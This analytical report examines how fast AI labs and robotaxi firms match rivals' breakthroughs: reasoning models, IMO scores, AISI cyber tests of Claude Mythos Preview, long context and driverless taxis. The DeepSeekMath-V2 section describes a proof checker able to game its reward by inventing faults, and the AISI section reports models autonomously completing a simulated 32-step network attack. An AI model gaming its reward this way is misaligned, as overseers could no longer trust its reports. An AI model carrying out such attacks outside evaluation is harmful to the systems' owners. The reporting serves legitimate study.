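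### How much DeepSeek and Moonshot owed to o1

DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, so the company already had the algorithm and experience using it. But it didn't announce a reasoning model until ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. This suggests that o1 gave DeepSeek a reason to apply the algorithm on a much larger scale and let the answers grow very long.

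DeepSeek may have run one experiment in the supplement before o1 came out, which would be strong evidence of parallel development. It applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own version trained to follow instructions. The supplement says "we conducted experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B (released August 2024) prior to the launch" of o1, but this could mean only that Alibaba had released the model by then.

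The second reading seems more likely. DeepSeek says it wanted a base model that had never seen a reasoning model's output. Alibaba released its model too early for it to have seen any, regardless of when the experiment took place. If DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1 came out, it had only a few weeks to do so.

OpenAI's influence is easier to see in Moonshot's work than in DeepSeek's. The k1.5 paper cites OpenAI's announcement of o1 where it proposes training chains of thought with reinforcement learning, and uses o1 as its main standard of comparison. Moonshot's researchers worked out the algorithm, the checking and the hardware themselves, but they credit OpenAI for the central idea. The paper doesn't establish what they would have done without that idea.

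### The distillation dispute

According to press reports, OpenAI's researchers suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. When Nature's referees asked about this, DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the reply was as convincing as a reply in any publication could be.

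DeepSeek admits that some web pages in its base model's training data contained a "significant number" of answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add such text on purpose. It gives the base model's knowledge cut-off as July 2024, and OpenAI did not release o1-preview until that September. The web pages should therefore have contained answers from ordinary chatbots such as GPT-4o, but none of o1's reasoning.

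The Qwen2-Math-7B result partly supports DeepSeek. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model that has never seen o1's outputs. The trained model also scored 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, against 4.6% for Alibaba's version. Alibaba released the base model before that exam existed, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the score.

But the experiment can't establish what went into R1. A developer might use a rival's outputs to save time even if it didn't need them, and 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%. The comparison is also with Alibaba's finished product, so it doesn't isolate how much reinforcement learning added to the base model. The result is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's early failure on another model of the same size. Alibaba had trained Qwen2-Math specifically for mathematics, and that training may have mattered more than the number of parameters.

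DeepSeek denies training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but outsiders can't check this because the company has not published its training data. The published method explains R1's performance well, so copying also seems unnecessary for the main result. I think o1 mostly influenced DeepSeek's decision to try, though OpenAI's outputs may also have helped to a lesser extent.

### After DeepSeek published the recipe

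From January 2025 anyone could download R1, read its full chain of thought and follow DeepSeek's description of the training, but DeepSeek had not released the data or training code. Open projects soon began to fill the gaps. TinyZero tried R1-Zero's method with small models on number puzzles, and Hugging Face's Open-R1 set out to recreate the missing data and code. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, provided an open training system. Its developers found that plain GRPO fell well short of DeepSeek's results on a model of similar size, so they had to add several techniques. One was to skip problems on which the model's answers were all correct or all wrong, since such problems give GRPO no training signal.

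DeepSeek's own reproduction shows why many followers preferred a shortcut. The company trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and separately trained the same base model on 800,000 examples from R1's training.

| Model with 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% |
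| Qwen2.5-32B trained on the R1 examples | 72.6% | 62.1% |

The examples averaged about 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion. Training on them two or three times takes roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek's base model. DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, showed its model's reasoning, so a team could now get a good small reasoning model without solving any of the problems that had slowed DeepSeek.

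Researchers also took up the method itself. Sun told Scientific American that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Some of the improvements they reported were less reliable than they looked. Many small-scale studies used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had probably seen some of the standard test problems in training. On those tests, even random rewards could seem to help, but on newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady gains. Further reinforcement learning on the small models distilled from R1 also showed little reliable benefit when researchers repeated the tests under the same conditions.

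## When rivals arrive almost together: Olympiad mathematics and Claude Mythos Preview

On Saturday 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. Google DeepMind announced the same score on the Monday, too soon for any lab to have trained a model in response. By comparison, DeepSeek had taken 69 days to respond to o1-preview.

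IMO contestants get six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42, and about 8% of contestants win gold. Contestants have to write proofs, so a program can't mark their work by comparing a final number with the right one, as it can for AIME.

### Two gold scores

OpenAI disclosed little about its model. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the model had followed the contestants' rules, with no tools or internet access, and written its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, and three former IMO medallists graded its work. Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and the use of more compute during answering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI said it had not trained the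 model specifically for the IMO.

DeepMind did prepare its model for the contest. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of Gemini that explores several solutions at once and can combine them before answering. DeepMind trained it on theorem-proving data with new reinforcement learning techniques, gave it a collection of good solutions, and put general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. The model solved the same five problems as OpenAI's.

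DeepMind said that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" its answers, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. *IMO 2025* (2025), a first-hand account of the contest, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few coordinators is very different from grading through channels that all the officials endorse. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* also raises concerns about scientific validity, since there were no details of what official certification would involve. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods or how much compute they used, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. These are good reasons not to compare the models directly with the contestants, but they have little bearing on who copied whom.

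The delay was also only two days partly because both companies were waiting for the same exam. They would have announced at about the same time even if one had been months ahead. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had held its result back at the request of the IMO's board, according to Willison's blog post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, which has the same title as DeepMind's post.

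### A test for parallel development

Development was parallel if the delay is shorter than the shortest time in which the follower could have done the work, because the follower must then have started before the demonstration. If the delay is longer, the follower could have started before or after the demonstration, and the dates don't show which.

DeepMind clearly passes this test, and its earlier work is also on record. In 2024, its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six IMO problems, for a silver-medal score of 28. Experts first had to translate those problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 model worked from the problems as written and finished within the contest's time limit.

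The shortest time a follower needs to reproduce a breakthrough depends on what it still has to do. Epoch AI's three-month figure is for a full training run, whereas R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took just over eight days.

Some followers don't need to train anything. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the paper on DeepSeek's own proof-writing model, cites two other results from July 2025. In one, Huang and Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could win gold at that year's IMO if it refined its own solutions. Without such help, the models that *MathArena* (2025) tested on the same problems scored below 40%. Because Huang and Yang used an existing model, they could have done this within days of the announcements. The other result is from a paper on Seed-Prover, a system that searches for proofs in a formal language and also solved five problems. Its developers would have had much more to build in those few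 days, so they more likely developed it in parallel than in response to the announcements.

The test covers only the demonstration in question. OpenAI and DeepMind didn't copy each other's gold-medal models in July 2025, but DeepMind's silver in 2024 had shown that the IMO was within reach, and o1 had shown that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's reasoning. A rival can also learn of a result through rumours or departing employees before the public hears of it, in which case the delay should be measured from when the rival found out. A follower that began work before the demonstration may still react by releasing its product sooner, as Baidu seems to have done after ChatGPT.

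### How DeepSeek trained a proof checker

DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November 2025, 129 days after DeepMind's announcement. That is long enough to have started afterwards.

DeepSeek had trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers, which doesn't work for proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how they trained a model to judge proofs and then used its judgments as the reward:

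1. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had an existing model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fundamentally flawed.
2. They trained a checker to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores, so predicting 0.5 for a proof that deserved 1 earned 0.5.
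3. The checker could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. They therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and included its verdict in the first checker's reward. The average quality of the first checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the second.
4. They trained a proof writer to produce a proof followed by an assessment of it. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward was

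reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-assessment

The last step rewards the model for reporting its mistakes. If it writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect, its self-assigned score is off by a full point and it gets nothing. If it instead rates the proof worthless and explains the faults correctly, it gets 0.24. A perfect proof with a correct assessment gets 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as possible before finishing.

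As the writer improved, its errors became harder to spot, so the checker needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had the first checker examine each new proof many times and had the second checker confirm any faults the first reported. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping if one passed all 64 checks. It solved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO, the same five as the models from OpenAI and DeepMind. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, compared with a best human score of 90.

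DeepSeek's own experts graded these proofs, and the IMO problems had been public for four months, so the result is weaker evidence than DeepMind's. But the detailed method is much more useful to other developers than anything OpenAI or DeepMind said in July.

DeepSeek had already published a formal prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, in April 2025. But Shao and colleagues call DeepMind's gold an "existence proof" that language models can check complex proofs. DeepMind hadn't said that its model worked by checking proofs, so this was DeepSeek's own inference. I think the 2025 announcements probably strengthened DeepSeek's confidence in proof checking, though it may well have chosen that approach before July.

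### The perfect scores of 2026

The 2026 IMO took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. Later that month two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their systems had scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved that score, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, that it had allowed no human intervention, and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading.

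Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) also reports that both results went through the IMO's official process. But the public evidence for the scores comes from the companies' statements, and NDTV quotes no confirmation from the IMO, whereas Dolinar had vouched for DeepMind's score by name in 2025. The claims are plausible. An investor, Deedy Das, reported perfect scores for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded that test, so it does little to check the official process.

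To solve the problems, Xiaohongshu built a system around a version of its model that wrote proofs repeatedly and used tools to evaluate and improve them, according to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026). OpenAI didn't let its model use tools in 2025, so the two models earned their scores under different conditions. Xiaohongshu's team had promised a full technical report within a week of launching the model but had not published it by 17 August.

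Both companies had a year to learn from the 2025 announcements, so the dates don't rule out imitation. DeepSeek's method had also been public for almost eight months before the contest. Xiaohongshu's cycle of writing, checking and improving resembles that method. The method probably helped Xiaohongshu more than the news of a gold medal did, but without a technical report this is a guess. Huawei's public statements provide even less evidence. No developer had shown a perfect score before, so neither company was reproducing one.

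A gold-medal score had meanwhile become cheap to achieve. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a software company's own test with blind grading, reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 30 points on the 2026 problems. The gold boundary that year was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). In 2025 it was 35, so the same score would have missed gold. Because the boundary changes from year to year, "gold-medal level" is a poor benchmark for measuring how quickly rivals catch up.

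### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, alongside a cybersecurity initiative called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the company considered the model too powerful for general release. The main concern was that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems with little human help.

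The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

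| Model | Results published | Attempts that completed all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |

With only ten attempts each, chance could easily account for the difference between 3 and 6. The newer version also completed AISI's second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it had improved. Neither network had active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that the models could break into a well-protected company.

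OpenAI's model also appeared in April, at most 23 days after Mythos Preview. That is far too short for a full training run, and OpenAI also had to test the model and prepare it for release, so it must have done most of the work before Anthropic's announcement.

A last-minute push on cyber ability is harder to rule out. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took eight days, which would fit into 23 days, and the newer version of Mythos Preview shows that a developer can noticeably improve an existing model in little more than a month. But I see no need for that explanation. In February, before either model appeared, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models then beat that trend. With the field improving this quickly, two leading companies could easily reach a similar level in the same month without either copying the other.

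### What restricted access withheld

Most rivals couldn't train on Mythos Preview's answers, run their own tests on it to find its weak points, or use it to judge its speed or likely size. This lack of access was a bigger obstacle for a company that relied on distillation than for one with a strong model and its own training methods. It can't have held OpenAI back much, since GPT-5.5 was nearly finished.

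Rivals still learned from the announcement that a language model could carry out a long attack from start to finish. From AISI's results, they could also see that using more compute on each task helped, as they could from OpenAI's charts for o1. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. Rivals would still have to work out how Anthropic had trained the model.

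### How open-weight models have done since

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) gives AISI's first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier on cyber tasks. The best open-weight model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June. On short tasks that test particular skills, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

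How far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro appears depends on the test. On the short tasks, it matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been the leading cyber model even when new. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them, though the long simulations are closer to what made Mythos Preview notable.

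Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, and planned to publish its parameters later that month. It beat GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly below the most recent leading models in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading models had improved since April, so this gap doesn't by itself show how far Kimi K3 was from the first Mythos Preview.

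If the gap of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of prediction because it estimated the gap from how open-weight models caught up with older systems, which came before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

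## Breakthroughs that took rivals a year or more: GPT-4, very long inputs and driverless taxis

Rivals took about a year to match GPT-4, whereas OpenAI had a model close to Claude Mythos Preview within 23 days. Google's Gemini 1.5 could accept a million tokens at once in February 2024. OpenAI took 14 months to sell a model that could do the same, and Anthropic took 18. Tesla needed about six years to build a driverless taxi fleet as large as the one Waymo opened to the public in October 2020. Everyone could see straight away that these results were possible, so something else must have held rivals back.

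### GPT-4: scores without a recipe

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, after studying whether the release would speed up its rivals. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the model only in outline, as a transformer trained in much the same way as InstructGPT. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. The next longest lead, o1's, lasted 98 days. The table combines Epoch AI's index scores with its estimates of training compute.

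| Model | Released | Months after GPT-4 | Index score | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 125.8 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | February 2024, announced December 2023 | 11, or 9 from the announcement | – | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 4 March 2024 | 12 | 126.9 | Unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 16 | 129.0 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
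| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 19 September 2024 | 18 | 129.1 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 21 | 133.0 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Gemini Ultra is the hardest model to compare with GPT-4. It never led the index, perhaps only because Epoch AI had too few results to score it. Google reported that it scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4% for GPT-4, but Google combined 32 attempts at each question for its own model. With the simpler method used for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. Nine months is therefore a generous estimate of how quickly Google caught up.

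GPT-4's lead lasted about a year, though its exact length is also uncertain. Claude 3 Opus scored only one point higher, and Epoch AI's margin of error for GPT-4 runs from 121.4 to 133.4. But the rivals released in 2023 were well behind. Anthropic's Claude 2, from July, scored 119.4, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, from December, scored 116.7. Both scored below even the weaker version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023, which scored 121.7.

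### Compute, engineering or secrecy?

GPT-4 took roughly 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3. It was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and few companies could have attempted a run of that size in early 2023. Meta was well funded but took several models to catch up. Llama 2, released in July 2023, used 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twenty-sixth of GPT-4's compute, and scored 113.2. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, released the following April, used ten times as much compute as Llama 2 and scored 122.5. Llama 3.1 405B used almost five times as much again and passed GPT-4. Meta also improved its data and methods between versions, so compute doesn't explain all of the improvement.

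Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but it inferred this from the model's benchmark scores, so using the estimate to explain those scores would be circular. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are better evidence because they draw on what is known about the hardware, though Epoch AI rates both as low-precision.

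Compute alone wasn't enough to match GPT-4 quickly. Google used more than twice GPT-4's compute to train Gemini Ultra, but announced the model nine months after GPT-4's release and released it two months later. Mistral, a French company, trained Mistral Large on about half of GPT-4's compute and released it in February 2024. It scored 120.9, despite almost a year of progress in the field.

Much of Google's delay may simply be the time such a project takes. Lee (2025) notes in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that GPT-4's training run lasted 90 to 100 days. OpenAI then spent about eight months testing and preparing the model before releasing it. A rival that started training on the day GPT-4 came out, and took as long as OpenAI over both steps, would have released its model in the middle of February 2024. Google opened Gemini Ultra to customers that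 month, and Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus on 4 March.

The match is partly luck, because rivals didn't all start on 14 March 2023 and could have spent less than eight months on testing. But the calculation shows that a company with enough chips, working at OpenAI's pace, would have taken about a year even if it had known exactly what to build, so a one-year delay doesn't need a special explanation.

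This also suggests that secrecy was the least important obstacle. Rivals needed at least seven months to beat GPT-3, whose design OpenAI had published, but only 130 days to match o1 in mathematics, even though OpenAI had hidden most of its method. These comparisons are rough because far fewer companies were trying to catch OpenAI in 2020 than in 2023. Secrecy probably caused rivals some failed experiments, but they already had the general approach.

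Later followers needed much less compute than GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored 125.4, almost level with GPT-4, using a seventh of the compute. DeepSeek-V3 scored seven points higher than GPT-4 using less than a sixth. Developers in 2024 had better data and more efficient designs, so a company that couldn't afford GPT-4's training run in 2023 could get the same performance more cheaply a year later. Some of the Qwen scores may be inflated, since Qwen2.5's training data is suspected of containing test problems.

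DeepSeek's 21 months is also an upper limit. Its model was so far ahead of GPT-4 that an earlier DeepSeek model may already have matched GPT-4. Epoch AI gives no score for DeepSeek-V2.5, from September 2024. Chinese companies had spent much of 2023 trying to match ChatGPT, an easier target.

### A million tokens of input

A language model can use only the text that fits in its context, which consists of its input plus what it has written so far. On 15 February 2024 Google announced that Gemini 1.5 Pro could accept up to a million tokens, enough for about 700,000 words or an hour of video. At first it offered this length only to a limited group of customers. OpenAI's best model at the time accepted 128,000 tokens and Anthropic's 200,000.

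| Developer | Comparable offer | Date | Months after Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Two million Chinese characters in Kimi, in limited testing | March 2024 | 1 |
| Alibaba | One million tokens in Qwen2.5-Turbo | November 2024 | 9 |
| MiniMax | Up to four million tokens in MiniMax-01, an open-weight model | January 2025 | 11 |
| OpenAI | One million tokens in GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 |
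| Anthropic | One million tokens in Claude Sonnet 4, as a test version | August 2025 | 18 |

Chinese developers were quicker than the American leaders despite having fewer advanced chips, which is a reason to doubt that technical difficulty explains the whole delay.

Long inputs require a lot of computation and memory. As with long videos, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a million tokens need about 61 times as many as 128,000. The model must also keep some numbers in memory for every token it has read. If these take up 400 kilobytes per token (an invented but realistic figure), a million tokens fill 400 gigabytes, or five chips with 80 gigabytes each, for one customer's question. The same memory could serve eight customers with 125,000 tokens each.

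Developers also have to train the model to use distant text, which is hard because most documents are short. And they need ways to divide one very long text among many chips. But researchers outside Google already knew how to do this. Two days before Google's announcement, a group at Berkeley published a seven-billion-parameter model that accepted a million tokens, using a method the group had described the previous October.

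Anthropic's case is the clearest. When it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that all three models could accept more than a million tokens, but it sold them with a limit of 200,000 and said it might offer more to selected customers who needed it. If the claim was true, Anthropic developed the ability in parallel with Google, had it within three weeks of Google's announcement, and chose for commercial reasons to wait another 17 months before selling it widely.

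Anthropic's claim does not show how well those models would have used such long inputs. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a planted sentence 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. This is an easy test, because the sentence has little to do with the text around it. OpenAI published harder tests alongside GPT-4.1. In one, the model had to find the correct one of two similar requests in a long conversation and repeat the reply to it. It succeeded about 57% of the time at 128,000 tokens and 46% at a million. In another, it had to follow links through a network described in the text, and its score fell from about 62% on inputs below 128,000 tokens to 19% on longer ones.

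OpenAI therefore matched the advertised length in 14 months, but not all of that length was equally useful. Google's figure comes from a different test, so it doesn't show whether Gemini 1.5 was better at such tasks.

Demand was probably modest as well. A million-token prompt cost $2 with GPT-4.1 at launch and $6 with Claude Sonnet 4. A customer who first searched the documents and sent only 10,000 relevant tokens would have paid OpenAI two cents. This approach was enough for many customers, so developers had little reason to hurry. Cost and weak demand explain Anthropic's delay better than a lack of know-how does. OpenAI said less about what it could do in 2024, so either explanation could account for its 14-month delay.

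### Waymo opens its taxis to the public

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, worked on driverless taxis for years before opening them to the public. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode through Austin in one of its self-driving cars, which had a top speed of 25 miles an hour (Waymo, 2020). By 2020, 5–10% of its rides were fully driverless, but these were open only to early customers who had signed confidentiality agreements.

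On 8 October 2020, Waymo opened the driverless service to the general public in Phoenix. Existing customers could hail a minivan from a fleet of more than 300 within an area of about 50 square miles, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. New customers could join within weeks. Waymo, the leader, took five years to get from Mahan's ride to a public service.

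| Service | First public rides with no safety monitor in the car | Months after Waymo | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Phoenix, October 2020 | 0 | 4,488 (November 2026) |
| Cruise (General Motors) | San Francisco, February 2022 | 16 | 950 (November 2023) |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | Wuhan and Chongqing, August 2022 | 22 | Over 1,000 (May 2025) |
| Zoox (Amazon) | Las Vegas, September 2025 | 59 | About 50 (late 2025) |
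| Tesla | Austin, January 2026 | 63 | 811 authorised in Texas (October 2026) |

Cruise and Baidu removed their safety monitors, employees who ride along and can stop the car, within two years of Waymo's launch. DeepSeek took about as long to pass GPT-4, but keeping a taxi service running safely proved much harder than removing the monitors.

In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding information about the accident. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

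Baidu's service grew much larger, with over 1,000 driverless cars by May 2025. It has also had trouble with roadworks, and in August 2025 one of its taxis fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger aboard. Zoox built a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, in which passengers face one another. Its service began with free rides around the Las Vegas Strip.

### Tesla's slow removal of the safety monitor

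Tesla launched its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors aboard, almost five years after Waymo's public launch. In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced rides without monitors aboard, but Hurd (2026) reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars* that the monitors had moved to cars that followed the taxis. As late as August, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* only that the Austin fleet seemed to be operating fully autonomously.

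Tesla started unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. On 3 September it added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. The number of Cybercabs there grew from fewer than 40 to more than 300 in about a month, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*. Waymo had a fleet of roughly that size in Phoenix six years earlier.

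As of October, Texas had authorised 362 of Tesla's Model Y cars and 449 Cybercabs to run without a driver, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). Not all of these cars were necessarily in service. In September, Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reported that Tesla still had a monitor in every car in the San Francisco Bay Area under California's permit rules. It also reported that Tesla had driven one million miles without supervision, while Waymo had passed 200 million. Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

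### Why seeing Waymo's taxis helped so little

Waymo's rivals already believed driverless cars could work, and had started on them years before October 2020. General Motors bought Cruise in 2016, and Musk promised a self-driving trip from Los Angeles to New York about nine years before a Tesla completed one in January 2026. By October 2020 the companies also knew they needed sensors, maps or cameras, and large amounts of driving data.

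They lacked reliable behaviour in rare situations. Even Waymo still has trouble with some of these. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 taxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. The problem came back in the autumn, when eight taxis entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Three more did so on 9 November, after Waymo had restricted where its cars could drive. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* takes these figures from Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator. None of the eleven cases caused a crash.

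The same filing describes a more unusual failure in May. A police officer was directing traffic by hand at a junction, and a Waymo taxi correctly stopped. Crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. When the junction cleared, the taxi drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. A developer could test its cars on the road for a very long time before encountering that sequence of events.

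In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over both problems (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred its taxis from freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. The regulator was also investigating how its cars behave around stopped school buses. Most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo had released a software fix (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

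Rivals can't easily copy whatever Waymo has learned from such cases. Distillation has no real equivalent here, because a passenger in a Waymo taxi sees only one ordinary journey. Simulation helps only with situations a developer has already thought of.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Even a rival with a safe car needs time to show that it is safe. If a type of accident happens r times per mile on average, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ r. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 3 ÷ (1.2 × 10^−8) = 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars have a lower death rate. Waymo, with 200 million miles, is only now approaching that distance.

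Safety claims about less serious accidents can be tested sooner because those accidents happen more often. Waymo says its cars have far fewer crashes that cause injuries than comparable human drivers, and 200 million miles is plenty to test such a claim.

Tesla's evidence is much thinner. In July 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Americans have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so a typical human driver would have had a 47% chance of covering the same distance without one. Tesla's record is therefore very weak evidence of safety, and it also depends on what counts as notable.

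In the newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) uses the regulator's more recent crash reports to argue that Tesla's taxi crashes have risen faster than the taxis' mileage, and points to five cases in which remote operators intervened. Motorhead is hostile to Tesla, but Tesla's own claim is no more neutral. The taxis have driven so few miles that a few crashes can change the rate a great deal, so neither side can settle the matter yet.

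Permits add more delay for driverless taxis, and California and Texas have different rules. New vehicles also face federal questions. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, and allowed only a 30-day extension for the answers. AI companies faced no comparable check before releasing a rival to GPT-4.

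### Was Tesla slow, or doing something else?

One reply is that Tesla chose a different product. Waymo built a small, expensive fleet for particular cities. Tesla sold driver-assistance software to its car owners, relied mainly on cameras, and hoped that one system would eventually drive almost anywhere. Unlike Waymo, Tesla could earn money from unfinished software. It had 1.74 million active subscriptions in October 2026, which would bring in about $2.1 billion a year at the American price of $99 a month, although not every customer pays that price.

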